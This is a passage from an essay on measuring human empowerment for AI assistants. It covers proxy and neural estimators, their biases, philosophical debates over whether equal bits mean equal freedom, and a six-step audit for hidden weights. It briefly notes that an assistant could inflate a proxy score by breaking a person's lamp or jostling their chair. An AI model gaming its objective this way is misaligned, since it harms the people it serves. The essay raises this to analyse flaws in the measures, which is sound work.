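Before learned estimates became practical, researchers studying assistance replaced empowerment with quantities that were easier to compute. For a user study with a simulated moon lander, *AvE* ran ten random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions in place of empowerment. This was fast enough for an automated copilot to learn while each of 20 people played. They landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the copilot trained without the variance term.

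Variance, however, is in squared units of distance, and it measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. If Ana can reach only two points ten metres apart, she has 1 bit and a variance of 25 square metres. If Ben can reach eleven points spaced a metre apart along a line, he has 3.46 bits and a variance of 10 square metres. The two measures therefore rank them in opposite orders. Variance also includes any scatter outside the person's control, and *AvE* acknowledges that its proxy assumes equal noise in every state.

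Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to increase another agent's choice, which they measured in several ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the agent can reach within n steps while following its own policy. Entropic choice is the entropy of the state it ends up in. They wanted helpers to learn only by watching, whereas estimating another agent's empowerment would have required a list of that agent's actions and a simulator.

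Taking the logarithm of a count of states converts it to bits, and this matters when adding empowerment across people. Opening Ana's door is worth 25 squares and letting Ben stop early is worth 6 records, but in bits the two are nearly equal, at 1 and 0.81.

Entropic choice is measured in bits, but it equals effective empowerment only in a deterministic world, because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues correct for one source of this uncertainty, the helper's own movements. Without this correction, a helper could raise Ana's score by pushing her chair around at random.

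The table compares the measures for a lamp with two states. The variance counts "on" as 1 and "off" as 0.

| Measure | Working lamp, owner tosses a coin | Lamp flickers at random, owner tosses a coin | Working lamp, owner always leaves it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Variance under random actions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
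| Discrete choice | 2 states | 2 states | 1 state |
| Entropic choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An assistant could therefore raise Ben's entropic choice by breaking his lamp so that it flickers. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the entropy of the agent's next action. That would give Ben one bit for pressing either of two dead buttons at random.

### Estimates from neural networks

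*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced these substitutes with contrastive learning. A neural network takes an action and several future states, only one of which actually followed the action, and learns to score that one highest. After training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely that state is after this action than in general. A second network learns the same task without the action as input. Subtracting its score from the first network's gives a quantity whose average is the mutual information plus an unknown constant.

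The paper notes that the constant doesn't affect the assistant's best course of action, which is true for the single user it assumes. If a designer trained separate networks for Ana and Ben, the constants could differ. The difference would be an offset, which distorts P but not a sum.

Song and colleagues, who use a similar method for AI agents that read and write text, note that the leftover terms can depend on the situation and the action. These terms disappear only with perfect training and unlimited alternatives to compare. If they vary between situations, they can distort a sum too.

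Song and colleagues checked their estimates against direct calculation in small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The average estimates converged to the calculated values, and the rank correlation across states was between 0.80 and 0.94. A rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the states. It would be just as high if every estimate were doubled and raised by three bits, so it is weak evidence that two people's estimates are comparable.

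Belikov describes a method that never overestimates effective empowerment, except through sampling error. A network uses the situation before and after an action to predict which action the person took. Better predictions raise the estimate, which reaches effective empowerment only when the network assigns the correct probabilities. Suppose Ben writes 0s and 1s equally often and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to each symbol he wrote. His estimate is 0.85 bits per symbol instead of 1, so it is about 3 bits too low over twenty symbols. More data can close this gap, but until then the method underestimates the empowerment of people whose actions are unfamiliar to the network.

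In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate potential empowerment, including the maximisation, from recordings alone. They train a controller for a simulated robot with 50 numbered skills so that each skill leads to a recognisably different future. The estimate is the mutual information between the skill's number and a later state, so it can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits.

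Garg and colleagues also adapted four earlier estimators to the same recordings and compared the resulting maps of empowerment in a maze and a football arena. One estimator was at its maximum almost everywhere, another gave virtually unbounded values, a third was noisy but captured the broad trends, and the fourth failed. Three of the four use single actions and one uses skills, so they don't all measure the same quantity. Garg and colleagues had no exact values to compare with, so they judged whether the maps looked sensible, for example whether empowerment peaked at junctions and fell in dead ends. Still, a team using the first estimator would report a tie between almost any two people, while a team using the second could report almost any gap.

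### Unequal amounts of data

A simpler method is to count how often each outcome follows each action and treat the frequencies as probabilities. In a noisy world, this usually overstates mutual information. With few observations, chance differences make actions look as if they have different effects, as *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains for recordings of nerve cells. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives a formula for the average error, which in bits is approximately

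(r − 1)(s − 1) ÷ (2n ln 2).

Here r is the number of actions, s is the number of outcomes and n is the number of observations.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have eight buttons that do nothing and a display that shows one of eight symbols at random, so both have zero bits of true empowerment. If the assistant has seen Ana press buttons 2,000 times and Ben 200 times, the formula gives her 0.018 spurious bits and him 0.18. Ben looks more powerful because the assistant has less data on him, and under P with ξ = 1 his weight falls by about a tenth relative to hers. Replacing Ben's display with one that shows sixteen random symbols raises his spurious bits to 0.38, which even a sum of people's bits would count as an improvement.

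Descriptions in ordinary language make this worse. Song and colleagues note that counting treats two wordings of the same situation as different outcomes, and they found much larger errors when they paraphrased the descriptions.

In a deterministic world, small samples have the opposite effect: they miss outcomes, which makes the estimate too low. In its grid world, *AvE* sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For Ana and Ben at three steps, 1,000 samples would almost certainly find all 25 squares and all 8 records. At twenty steps, Ben has about a million possible records, but 1,000 samples can find at most 1,000 of them, which gives him 9.97 bits instead of 20. Ana's 1,000 random walks would end on about 180 of her 841 squares, which gives her 7.5 bits instead of 9.72, so Ben's lead would shrink from 10.3 bits to 2.5.

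These errors shrink as the data grow, and teams can correct for some of them by subtracting the formula's value from the estimate. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) instead ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on samples of different sizes, plotted the estimates against 1/n and extended the line to 1/n = 0. The bias also depends on how many actions and outcomes each person has, so giving everyone the same number of observations doesn't equalize it.

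### Ceilings on the estimate

Some contrastive methods use the value of their training objective as the estimate. With N false alternatives for each true example, that value can't exceed log₂(N + 1) bits. One of the estimators that Garg and colleagues tested used seven alternatives, so its ceiling was 3 bits.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose evenly among their outcomes at three steps. Even a perfectly trained network with seven alternatives would estimate 2.25 bits for Ben instead of 3, and 2.73 for Ana instead of 4.64, because an alternative sometimes matches the true example. The gap between them would shrink from 1.64 bits to 0.48. Improvements for people near the ceiling would also barely raise their scores, so an assistant that adds them up would favour people with fewer bits, even though nobody chose an inequality-averse rule.

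Recording more behaviour doesn't raise this ceiling unless the team also uses more alternatives. Measuring Ben's 20 bits this way would take over a million alternatives per example. The methods that subtract one network's score from another's have no such fixed limit, but too few alternatives can still bias them.

A broader limit applies to any method whose answer is very probably no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the data look like. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that such an answer can't be much more than the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. Ben's 60 bits after sixty steps would require about a billion billion observations. A team that knows how his record works can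 avoid the problem by counting the possible records, but real lives rarely follow such simple rules.

Estimation errors tend to be largest for people with the most bits. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) tested a range of estimators on data with known mutual information. On one kind of data, with 10,000 samples, the error of a widely used contrastive estimator rose from 0.02 when the true value was 1 to 0.27 at 5 and 3.93 at 10.

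### Options that the data don't show

More recordings of the same behaviour don't show what else a person could do. Garg and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that could dribble a ball, kick it or walk away. In one set of recordings, the robot nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. Their method has a setting that keeps its learned skills close to the recorded behaviour. At a moderate value, estimated empowerment correctly peaked around the ball. At ten times that value, it dipped there because the method never learned the alternatives to dribbling.

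Switching the setting off wasn't an option, because it also stops the method from relying on actions that the recordings don't cover. With more varied recordings, a much wider range of values for the setting worked. For Ana and Ben, a single value could be too strict for whichever has the more regular habits. If Ana always takes the same route home, recording a thousand more journeys won't show whether she could take another.

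A team could fill this gap with data from other people, for example by assuming that Ana can use the side gate because Ben has used it. But if the gate has a step and Ana uses a wheelchair, the estimate would include an option she doesn't have. Checking the gate or asking Ana would help more than recording either of them further.

Recorded behaviour can also suggest influence where there is none. Suppose Ana takes an umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain. Her choice then carries information about whether the street will be wet, and an estimator that leaves out the forecast would credit her with bits of control over the weather. More data would make the estimate more precise without removing the error. Salge and colleagues therefore require the table of probabilities to describe what happens when somebody sets the action from outside, for instance by having Ana toss a coin each morning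 to decide whether to take the umbrella.

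## Judging whether equal bits mean equal power

Suppose a modeller has settled all these choices in the same way for two people and has calculated both scores exactly. Ana can move to any of eight towns this year. Ben has to stay where he is, but he can paint his front door any of eight colours. Each makes one decision whose result is certain, so each has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Neither score contains a spurious offset or scale factor, yet few people would say that Ana and Ben have equal power.

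Their bits might still be equal in some other sense that matters morally. Defenders of the comparison could look for such a sense in communication engineering, the psychology of perception or the philosophy of freedom.

### Sending messages through the world

Claude Shannon established the practical meaning of channel capacity in 1948. Someone who uses a channel many times can send information at any rate below its capacity with as small a risk of error as they like, but can't do so at any rate above it. If Ana agreed a code with a friend, she could send any one of eight messages by her choice of town. Ben could do the same with his door, so in this sense their 3 bits are exactly equal. This equality is a matter of fact, because two engineers with the same table of probabilities would calculate the same capacity, whatever they thought of Ana and Ben.

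Shannon's guarantee holds only in the long run, however. The unreliable lamp, which does the opposite of what the switch is set to do one time in ten, has a capacity of 0.53 bits. Over a million presses, its owner could use an error-correcting code to send more than 500,000 yes-or-no answers with hardly any risk of a mistake. With a single press, any answer they send has a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone with three such lamps has 1.59 bits, more than the 1 bit from a perfect lamp. But if they set all three lamps alike and their friend goes by the majority, the friend gets the wrong answer 2.8% of the time. Many important choices come only once. A patient choosing a treatment can't repeat the choice a million times to correct errors, so bits from noisy choices may be worth less to that patient than the same number of bits from reliable ones.

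Capacity also leaves out what the messages are worth. Shannon set their meaning aside because it doesn't affect the engineering. A cable that can carry a marriage proposal can carry a shopping list of the same length. Bits are interchangeable for a sender because the receiver can translate any eight signals into any eight messages. Ben can't do the same with his options, because no code can turn having a green door into living by the sea. If a friend might see the green door and drive him to the coast, a model that followed events for long enough would already count the coast among his outcomes. Equal capacity is a good reason to call two channels equal, but it gives an assistant no reason to treat a new town for Ana and a new colour for Ben as equally important.

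### Just-noticeable differences as equal units

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a different natural unit, the smallest step in pleasure that a person can notice. He wanted to treat every such step as equal, whoever feels it. As Ng recounts in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Edgeworth thought this equality was "a first principle incapable of proof". Later economists have tried to derive it from weaker assumptions.

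Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference, or jnd, as the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect with some set probability, usually 75%. Duncan Luce brought the idea into the theory of choice in 1956 with the example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste one extra grain, so a coffee drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 for every n, but most drinkers still care whether their coffee is sweet. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only if

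u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where u is the person's utility and δ is their threshold. Economists can normally stretch a utility scale however they like, provided the order of the options stays the same. Here they also have to preserve the number of δ-sized steps between options, so the steps provide a unit.

*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses these steps to compare people. Its main axiom, Consistency, applies when only one person's goods change. Society must then prefer the change exactly when that person does, and be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference.

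Suppose Ana's utility rises by exactly δ, the largest rise she can fail to notice. Society's score must then rise by exactly its own threshold. If it rose by more, society would prefer a change that Ana can't detect. If it rose by less, society would ignore some slightly larger changes that she can detect. The same is true of Ben, whatever anyone else has. For changes in whole steps, society's score must therefore be

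c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ,

where uᵢ and δᵢ are person i's utility and threshold, δ₀ is society's threshold and c is a constant. Each person's weight is proportional to the inverse of their jnd.

Counting noticeable steps often gives sensible answers. If Ana notices every extra 50 metres she has to walk and Ben notices only every 200, a parking space 400 metres nearer is worth eight steps to her and two to him. Argenziano and Gilboa use reserved parking for disabled drivers as an example. They also argue that the rule supports progressive taxation, because $100 buys more noticeable steps for a poor person than for a rich one.

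Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same result in 1975 from the principle that x is better for society than y if at least half the population prefers x and nobody prefers y. Ng infers that social welfare stays the same if half the people gain an amount just too small to notice while the other half lose such an amount. It follows that these small units count the same whoever gains or loses them. In a group of four, for example, suppose persons 1 and 2 each gain one unit while 3 and 4 each lose one, and then persons 1 and 3 each gain one while 2 and 4 each lose one. Neither change affects social welfare, but together they leave person 1 two units up, person 4 two units down and the others where they started.

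In a 2024 reply to Argenziano and Gilboa, Ng points out that their weighted rule is the same as his unweighted one. He converts everyone's utility into just-noticeable differences before adding, while they add utilities in arbitrary units and use the weights to correct for the units. They also criticise his majority principle because, in a society of two, it would approve taking a cent from one person who wouldn't notice the loss and giving it to the other, who would notice the gain. Ng answers that their own sum would approve this too.

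### Whether finer perception should earn more weight

Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that noticing finer differences shouldn't give a person more moral weight. Someone who notices only a few differences may care far more about each one than someone who notices hundreds.

Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar difficulty. If one of two bottles of wine is much better than the other, their rule gives the better one to a connoisseur, who perceives many steps between them, and the other to a layperson who can barely tell them apart. They accept that this seems unfair, and say this is because we expect the layperson to be able to learn and suspect that the connoisseur learned by being rich enough to drink good wine.

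They therefore add a second period to the model. In the first period, w bottles of fine wine give a person A·ln(1 + w) jnds, where A is the person's sensitivity. Drinking them raises their sensitivity in the second period to A + B(1 − e^(−w)), where B is their ability to learn. Suppose there are two fine bottles in each period. The connoisseur has an A of 1 and nothing left to learn, and the layperson starts with an A of 0. If the layperson's B is 2, giving each person one bottle per period produces 2.26 jnds, compared with 2.20 if the connoisseur drinks all four. But if B is 1, so that the layperson could at best become as sensitive as the connoisseur, sharing equally produces only 1.82 jnds, and the connoisseur should have all the bottles.

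Argenziano and Gilboa note that adding more periods strengthens the case for educating the layperson, but this reply helps only people who can learn. Someone who has permanently lost their sense of smell would get none of the fine wine under any version of the model. Ng argues that society has no reason to discount anyone's utility, because utility is already what people ultimately want. That is a reason not to give extra weight to the worse off, but it doesn't address Arrow and Sen's doubt about whether one noticeable step is the same amount of utility for two people.

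A similar issue arises in empowerment if a model counts outcomes as distinct only when the person can tell them apart. Suppose Ana notices differences of one centimetre in her position and Ben notices differences of ten, and each can go anywhere in a room five metres square. She has 17.93 bits and he has 11.29, as if the modeller had used a finer grid for her. If the floor gets bigger, both gain the same number of bits, so a sum gives Ana no extra weight. But a sum gives more weight to freeing her wheelchair from a rail than to freeing his, because being able to move in a second dimension adds more bits for her. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule P with ξ = 1, a small gain in bits for Ana counts a hundredth as much as the same gain for Ben. Arrow and Sen's objection therefore applies to some uses of a sum, while P can penalise a person for perceiving more.

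The arguments for Edgeworth's unit don't carry over to empowerment, because his unit is a step in preference. Ben can tell a green door from a blue one without caring which he has. If he feels that way about all eight colours, no two of them differ by even one jnd of utility, but he still has 3 bits. An assistant that raises Ana's bits can also violate Consistency, by moving her to a draughty hall with many exits when she would rather stay by the fire. Argenziano and Gilboa also say explicitly that jnds let us compare gains and losses but not levels, so even if the theory applied to bits, it would support adding them up, not using P or the minimum.

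### Counting options as freedom

Some economists have tried to measure freedom without using preferences at all. They rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set offers. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
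- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options. To see why, take two of Ana's towns, p and q, and two of Ben's colours, r and s. By the first axiom, {p} and {r} are equal. Adding q to both makes {p, q} equal to {q, r}. The sets {q} and {s} are also equal, and adding r to both makes {q, r} equal to {r, s}. So the two towns offer as much freedom as the two colours, and similar steps work for sets of any size. The second axiom ensures that larger sets rank higher.

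In a deterministic world, empowerment produces the same ranking, because log₂ K rises with K. These axioms are therefore the most direct argument that Ana's eight towns and Ben's eight colours make them equally free, if we also assume that a given set offers the same freedom to anyone who has it. But the axioms give only an order, and K, K² and log₂ K all fit it, so the axioms don't imply the assumption behind a sum of bits, that going from 8 options to 16 is as large a gain as going from 25 to 50.

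Pattanaik and Xu call the counting rule naive, and simple cases support them. Suppose Ana can travel to work only by train and Ben only in a red car. The first axiom implies that they are equally free. If each can also use a blue car, the third axiom implies that they remain equally free, although Ana can now choose between rail and road while Ben can choose only the colour of his car. The first axiom is just as doubtful, because it makes a person who can only stay in a prison cell as free as one who can only stay in a comfortable house.

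Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, treats counting options as the rule for a case with no preferences. When a person has a single known preference, a set of options is as good as its best option. When a person might have any of several preferences, one set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if it serves every one of those preferences at least as well. The case for counting is therefore strongest when we know nothing about what people might want, but we usually know something about their preferences in cases involving towns or front doors.

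### Suppes's freedom in bits

In *The nature and measurement of freedom* (1996), the philosopher Patrick Suppes measures freedom in bits by calculating the entropy of the shares of people who choose each option. By this measure, applied to the popular vote, the freest American presidential elections between 1824 and 1992 were those of 1860 and 1912, at 1.87 bits each. Suppes names the 1964 election as the least free, at 0.98 bits.

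This measure is closer to effective empowerment than to capacity, because it uses what people actually chose. A landslide of 90% to 10% scores 0.47 bits even if every voter was free to vote either way. Suppes concedes that this criticism has some merit, but replies that a free political process will usually show up in the results, and that results are much easier to measure than the fairness of a campaign.

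Suppes also argues for comparing such scores across unrelated activities. He treats repeated choices in a market as a random process with an entropy rate, in bits per choice. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that two processes with the same rate are isomorphic if the choices within each are independent. This means that we can pair each event in one process with an equally probable event in the other while preserving the order of time. Suppes concludes that two isomorphic markets are equally free. In his data, people choosing among eight soft drinks had a rate of 1.85 bits and Americans choosing among four groups of car makers had a rate of 1.84, so the two markets were almost equally free.

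However, the pairing preserves only probabilities. It is a more sophisticated version of pairing each of Ana's towns with one of Ben's colours. Suppes acknowledges that isomorphic markets can differ considerably in other ways, but says this is the right level of abstraction because otherwise we couldn't compare the freedom of different markets. That is a reason to want such a measure, but it doesn't show that what the measure leaves out is unimportant.

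Suppes adjusts the measure for options that are too much alike. The economist Ken Binmore had asked him about an election between two candidates with essentially the same politics. Suppes lists m relevant yes-or-no properties, sorts the candidates into 2^m possible types and calculates the entropy over types, so two candidates of the same type give zero bits. He adds that weighting the types by importance would be more realistic, since a candidate's views on foreign policy matter more to almost everybody than their views on the budget for national parks.

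His formula for doing this gives strange results. Two equally popular types score 1 bit if they have equal weight, but 1.74 bits if one has nine times the weight of the other, even though two options can provide at most 1 bit without weighting. A better formula might fix that, but someone would still have to decide which properties matter and how much.

### Traffic lights and religion

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued that nobody can judge how free people are without deciding which of their options are significant. He compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. Traffic lights stopped nearly all Londoners every day, while only a minority of them practised a religion. If we count the acts that each country prevents, Albania could be the freer country because it had fewer traffic lights. Taylor thought this was absurd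 because worship matters far more to people than crossing a road a minute sooner, so only the ban on worship is a serious loss of freedom.

Suppose a Londoner meets 20 red lights a day, and each removes the choice between crossing now and waiting. For a believer in Albania, a ban on religious services removes one choice a week, whether to attend. At one bit per choice, the Londoner loses 140 bits a week and the believer loses 1.

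Ian Carter (*A Measure of Freedom*, 1999) and Matthew Kramer (*The Quality of Freedom*, 2003) argue that we can measure a person's overall freedom. Carter argues that freedom has value beyond that of particular options, partly because we can't be sure which options we will want. He counts the combinations of actions a person can perform instead of single actions, which is close to counting whole paths in an empowerment model. Counting combinations captures the effect of laws that punish an act without making it physically impossible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains.

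Suppose Ben makes one yes-or-no decision a month for a year, starting with whether to attend a religious service. He has 2¹² = 4,096 possible years, or 12 bits. Then the government introduces a law that sends anyone who attends to prison for the other eleven months. Ben can still attend, but only one of his possible years now includes attending. That leaves him with 2,049 possible years, or just over 11 bits, almost the same as the 2,048 he would have if someone had locked the church.

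Carter can therefore reply to Taylor without ranking religion above traffic. A government that suppresses religion has to stop people from meeting, teaching, publishing and travelling, which removes an enormous number of combinations of actions. A red light leaves most of a person's plans for the day intact. This reply is strong for the real Albania, but it depends on how a government enforces its ban. If a government could end worship by making one half-hour a week unavailable and changing nothing else, a count of combinations would show only a small loss. Kramer also defends measuring freedom but, unlike Carter, accepts that a measure of overall freedom needs some evaluation of how much different options matter.

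### How many options there are

Any such count also depends on where one option ends and the next begins. We could divide green into forty shades, or each of Ana's towns into a thousand addresses. Philosophers call this the problem of individuating options. *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists it among the main obstacles to measuring overall freedom, along with how to weight options and whether variety should count.

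Carter responds by describing actions physically. He imagines a grid that divides space and time into small, equal units, the same for everybody, and distinguishes actions by the units they occupy. The number of actions grows without limit as the units shrink, but Carter thinks that only proportions matter, and these can stay the same. If Ana can use a floor of 50 square metres and Ben one of 25, she has twice as many positions at any resolution, so her lead is always 1 bit.

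This works for two people on floors, but not if Ben's wheelchair runs on a rail, because a finer grid then multiplies Ana's positions more than his. Dividing time more finely causes a different problem. Suppose Ana chooses among four actions every minute and Ben between two. If every combination counts, ten minutes give her 20 bits and him 10. If half-minute steps let them choose twice as often, they have 40 and 20. Her score is still double his, but her lead has grown from 10 bits to 20, so she has about a million times as many combinations as he has, instead of about a thousand.

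The grid would probably give Ana more freedom than Ben in the original example, because moving between towns covers more ground than painting a door. Most people would agree, but not because of the distance. The same grid gives more freedom to somebody who can drive anywhere in an empty desert than to somebody who can attend any of eight universities on one street. A judge who signs or refuses to sign a release order moves a pen only a few centimetres. The model could include the consequences of the signature, but the count would then depend on how far into the future it ran and which consequences it included.

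### Robbins, Harsanyi and the old problem of comparing utility

Economists had similar arguments about utility long before anyone proposed empowerment. Narens and Luce (1983) quote William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparisons between minds were not scientific, though he didn't think people should stop making them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he described his own comparisons as closer to value judgements than to verifiable facts. He thought the assumption of equality between people came from outside economics and was justified ethically, and that his disagreement with economists who considered it scientific made little practical difference. Mises Wire quotes his view that political calculations which don't treat people as equal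 are, in most cases, "morally revolting".

Bits avoid Jevons's problem because a modeller can calculate them from a table of actions and outcomes without knowing how anybody feels. But they don't resolve the part of the difficulty that Robbins considered ethical. Even if Ana and Ben both have 3 bits, it doesn't follow from information theory that an assistant should give one more bit for Ana the same importance as one more bit for Ben.

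In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard attacked Robbins's version of the equality assumption, that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction, and complained that it was hard even to make sense of. Equal capacity in bits is much easier to make sense of, because we can state exactly what it means and check whether two people have it. This is an advantage over utility, but bits could still be the wrong quantity to equalise.

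John Harsanyi took a more optimistic view of comparing utility. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) summarises his 1955 result that, under certain conditions, society's preferences must follow a weighted average of individual utilities. The conditions don't determine the weights. To compare people, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who could take anyone's place, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and who has preferences about whose place to take.

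If such an observer knew only that Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, the observer would have no reason to prefer either place, but would lack the information to judge them equally good. Once the observer learned about the towns and the doors, Ana's place would probably look much better. Empowerment leaves out that information, so an appeal to Harsanyi can't justify treating Ana's and Ben's bits as equal.

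### Fact, convention or judgement

Once the model is fixed, it is a matter of fact whether Ana and Ben can each choose among eight outcomes. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know how much information each could send. An assistant choosing which of them to help needs a further reason to give their bits equal importance.

People could supply that reason by agreeing on a convention, as they do in elections. Each voter gets one vote, and most people accept this as fair even though some voters care more about the result than others. Rescaling everybody's scores to the same range or variance would be another convention. An agreement about bits would be harder to protect than one about votes, because a modeller can raise Ben's score by splitting his outcomes more finely, and votes can't be inflated this way. People would therefore have to agree on the actions, outcomes and horizon as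 well as the formula, preferably before they knew whom these choices would favour.

On Taylor's view, we also have to judge which options matter. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls understood claims about equal liberty as claims about a list of specific liberties, which we choose because of other values. Economists also need judgement when they weigh policies by their effects on rich and poor. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that people have to use their judgement to set the weights because no objective method exists for comparing utility.

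Accepting this brings back the questions about people's wants that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Ana and Ben could each say which of their options matter, but somebody would still have to compare how much Ana's towns matter to her with how much Ben's door matters to him.

A convention looks adequate when people's options are of the same kind. If Ana and Ben live in identical flats and each lacks a key to the same garden, any reasonable judgement about gardens applies to both of them, so the comparison doesn't require one. Counting towns and colours equally is much harder to defend. It would let the assistant treat eight more colours for Ben as equal to eight more towns for Ana, since each adds one bit. Ben could reasonably object that he had asked for a way to leave, which more paint colours don't give him.

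## Finding the weights hidden in a model

Before people can agree to count each other's bits equally, they need to know how equal counting would affect them. They can't learn this from the aggregation formula alone, because part of each person's implicit weight comes from the action sets, horizons and tracked variables used to compute their score. Someone with access to the model can measure these weights by experimenting on it.

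Statisticians who study league tables face a similar problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a dean who ranks her staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated and the publication scores have seven times the variance of either of the others. The squared correlation between the average and the publication score is 0.78, compared with 0.11 for teaching. The dean meant the three to be equally important, but her ranking depends mostly on publications. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' actual influence. In most cases, the components were correlated in such a way that no choice of weights could produce the stated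 importance.

Suppose an assistant adds up people's bits, and its possible acts change Ben's score by several bits but Ana's by only a tenth of a bit. Ben's score will then almost entirely determine which act it chooses. That may be right, because Ben may have more at stake. But Ben's model may instead produce more bits for the same improvement, and an audit should check which explanation is correct.

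### An audit in six steps

1. List every modelling choice for each person separately: the action set, the length of a step, the horizon, the tracked variables, their resolution, the assumed noise, the estimator and the amount of data. Mark the choices that differ between people.
2. Pick some real improvements as test cases and describe them physically, for example as a ramp or a faster tool.
3. Compute how much each improvement raises the assistant's objective.
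4. Put two people in the same physical situation and check that they score the same.
5. Change one modelling choice at a time, within a defensible range, and record whether the assistant's decision changes.
6. Change several choices together.

The first step is hard because people make many of these choices without noticing. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who takes the logarithm of everyone's income because that is common practice. Whether Ana may stand still is probably a similar choice, since a modeller would copy the list of moves from an earlier program without thinking about it.

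The audit has to judge the size of the improvement in each test case without using bits, or it would be circular. The easiest case is the same improvement for two people, such as a key to the same garden. If the objective rises twice as much when Ana gets the key as when Ben does, her implicit weight is twice his. When the improvements differ in kind, the ratio of the two increases shows only the rate at which the model trades one improvement for the other, and someone still has to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

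It helps if the person looking for hidden weights didn't build the model. Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming of their approach, in which outsiders look for ways to make it fail. They say "convenient" inaccuracies could enter through the world model's level of detail and the choice of possible goals.

### The exchange test

The fourth step is an exchange test, which puts Ana at Ben's desk with his pen and task for the same number of steps. Everything else the modeller has entered under her name stays the same. Ben scores 6 bits at this desk because his model counts his eight inks. If Ana scores 3 bits there, the extra 3 bits in Ben's score come from the model, since the situation is the same.

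One situation can't show whether the error is an offset or a scale factor, so the test needs at least two. Suppose the task now lasts five steps and Ana scores 5 bits. If Ben scores 8, the gap is still 3 bits and he has an offset. If he scores 10, he has a scale factor of 2. In general, with Ana's and Ben's scores in situations 1 and 2,

a = (Ben₂ − Ben₁) ÷ (Ana₂ − Ana₁) and b = Ben₁ − a·Ana₁,

where a and b are Ben's scale factor and offset relative to Ana. A third situation would show whether a straight line describes the difference at all.

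The physical situation has to include people's bodies and equipment. If Ana uses a wheelchair and there is a step in front of the door, Ben must take the wheelchair too. Otherwise the test would treat a real difference in what they can do as a modelling error. The test should also cover the whole process from recordings to scores. An estimator given 2,000 of Ana's button presses and 200 of Ben's can score them differently at the same desk, even if it uses the same formula for both.

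This test can detect personal offsets and scale factors that Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom misses. But a model can pass it and still favour one kind of life over another. If the modeller uses a ten-centimetre grid for everyone, Ana and Ben will score the same as each other on the floor, and the same as each other at the desk. The fine grid still adds bits for whoever is on the floor and none for whoever is at the desk, and only the test cases can reveal this.

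### Doubling Ana's speed or giving Ben a third symbol

Suppose the assistant can either double Ana's speed, so that she makes two moves per step, or give Ben a third symbol. With a horizon of three steps, Ana can now reach the 25 squares within three moves, and at double speed she could reach the 85 squares within six. Ben's possible records would rise from 2³ = 8 to 3³ = 27. The gains are

- Ana: log₂(85/25) = 1.766 bits
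- Ben: log₂(27/8) = 1.755 bits.

A sum therefore favours Ana by about a hundredth of a bit. With a horizon of ten steps, Ana would go from 221 squares to 841 and gain 1.93 bits, while Ben would go from 1,024 records to 59,049 and gain 5.85, so the sum would favour Ben by 3.92 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's rule P with ξ = 1 reverses both choices. At three steps, helping Ana gives a total of 1/85 + 1/8 = 0.137, so P is 2.87. Helping Ben gives 1/25 + 1/27 = 0.077, so P is 3.70 and the assistant helps Ben. At ten steps, helping Ana gives 1/841 + 1/1,024 = 0.00217, so P is 8.85. Helping Ben gives 1/221 + 1/59,049 = 0.00454, so P is 7.78 and the assistant helps Ana.

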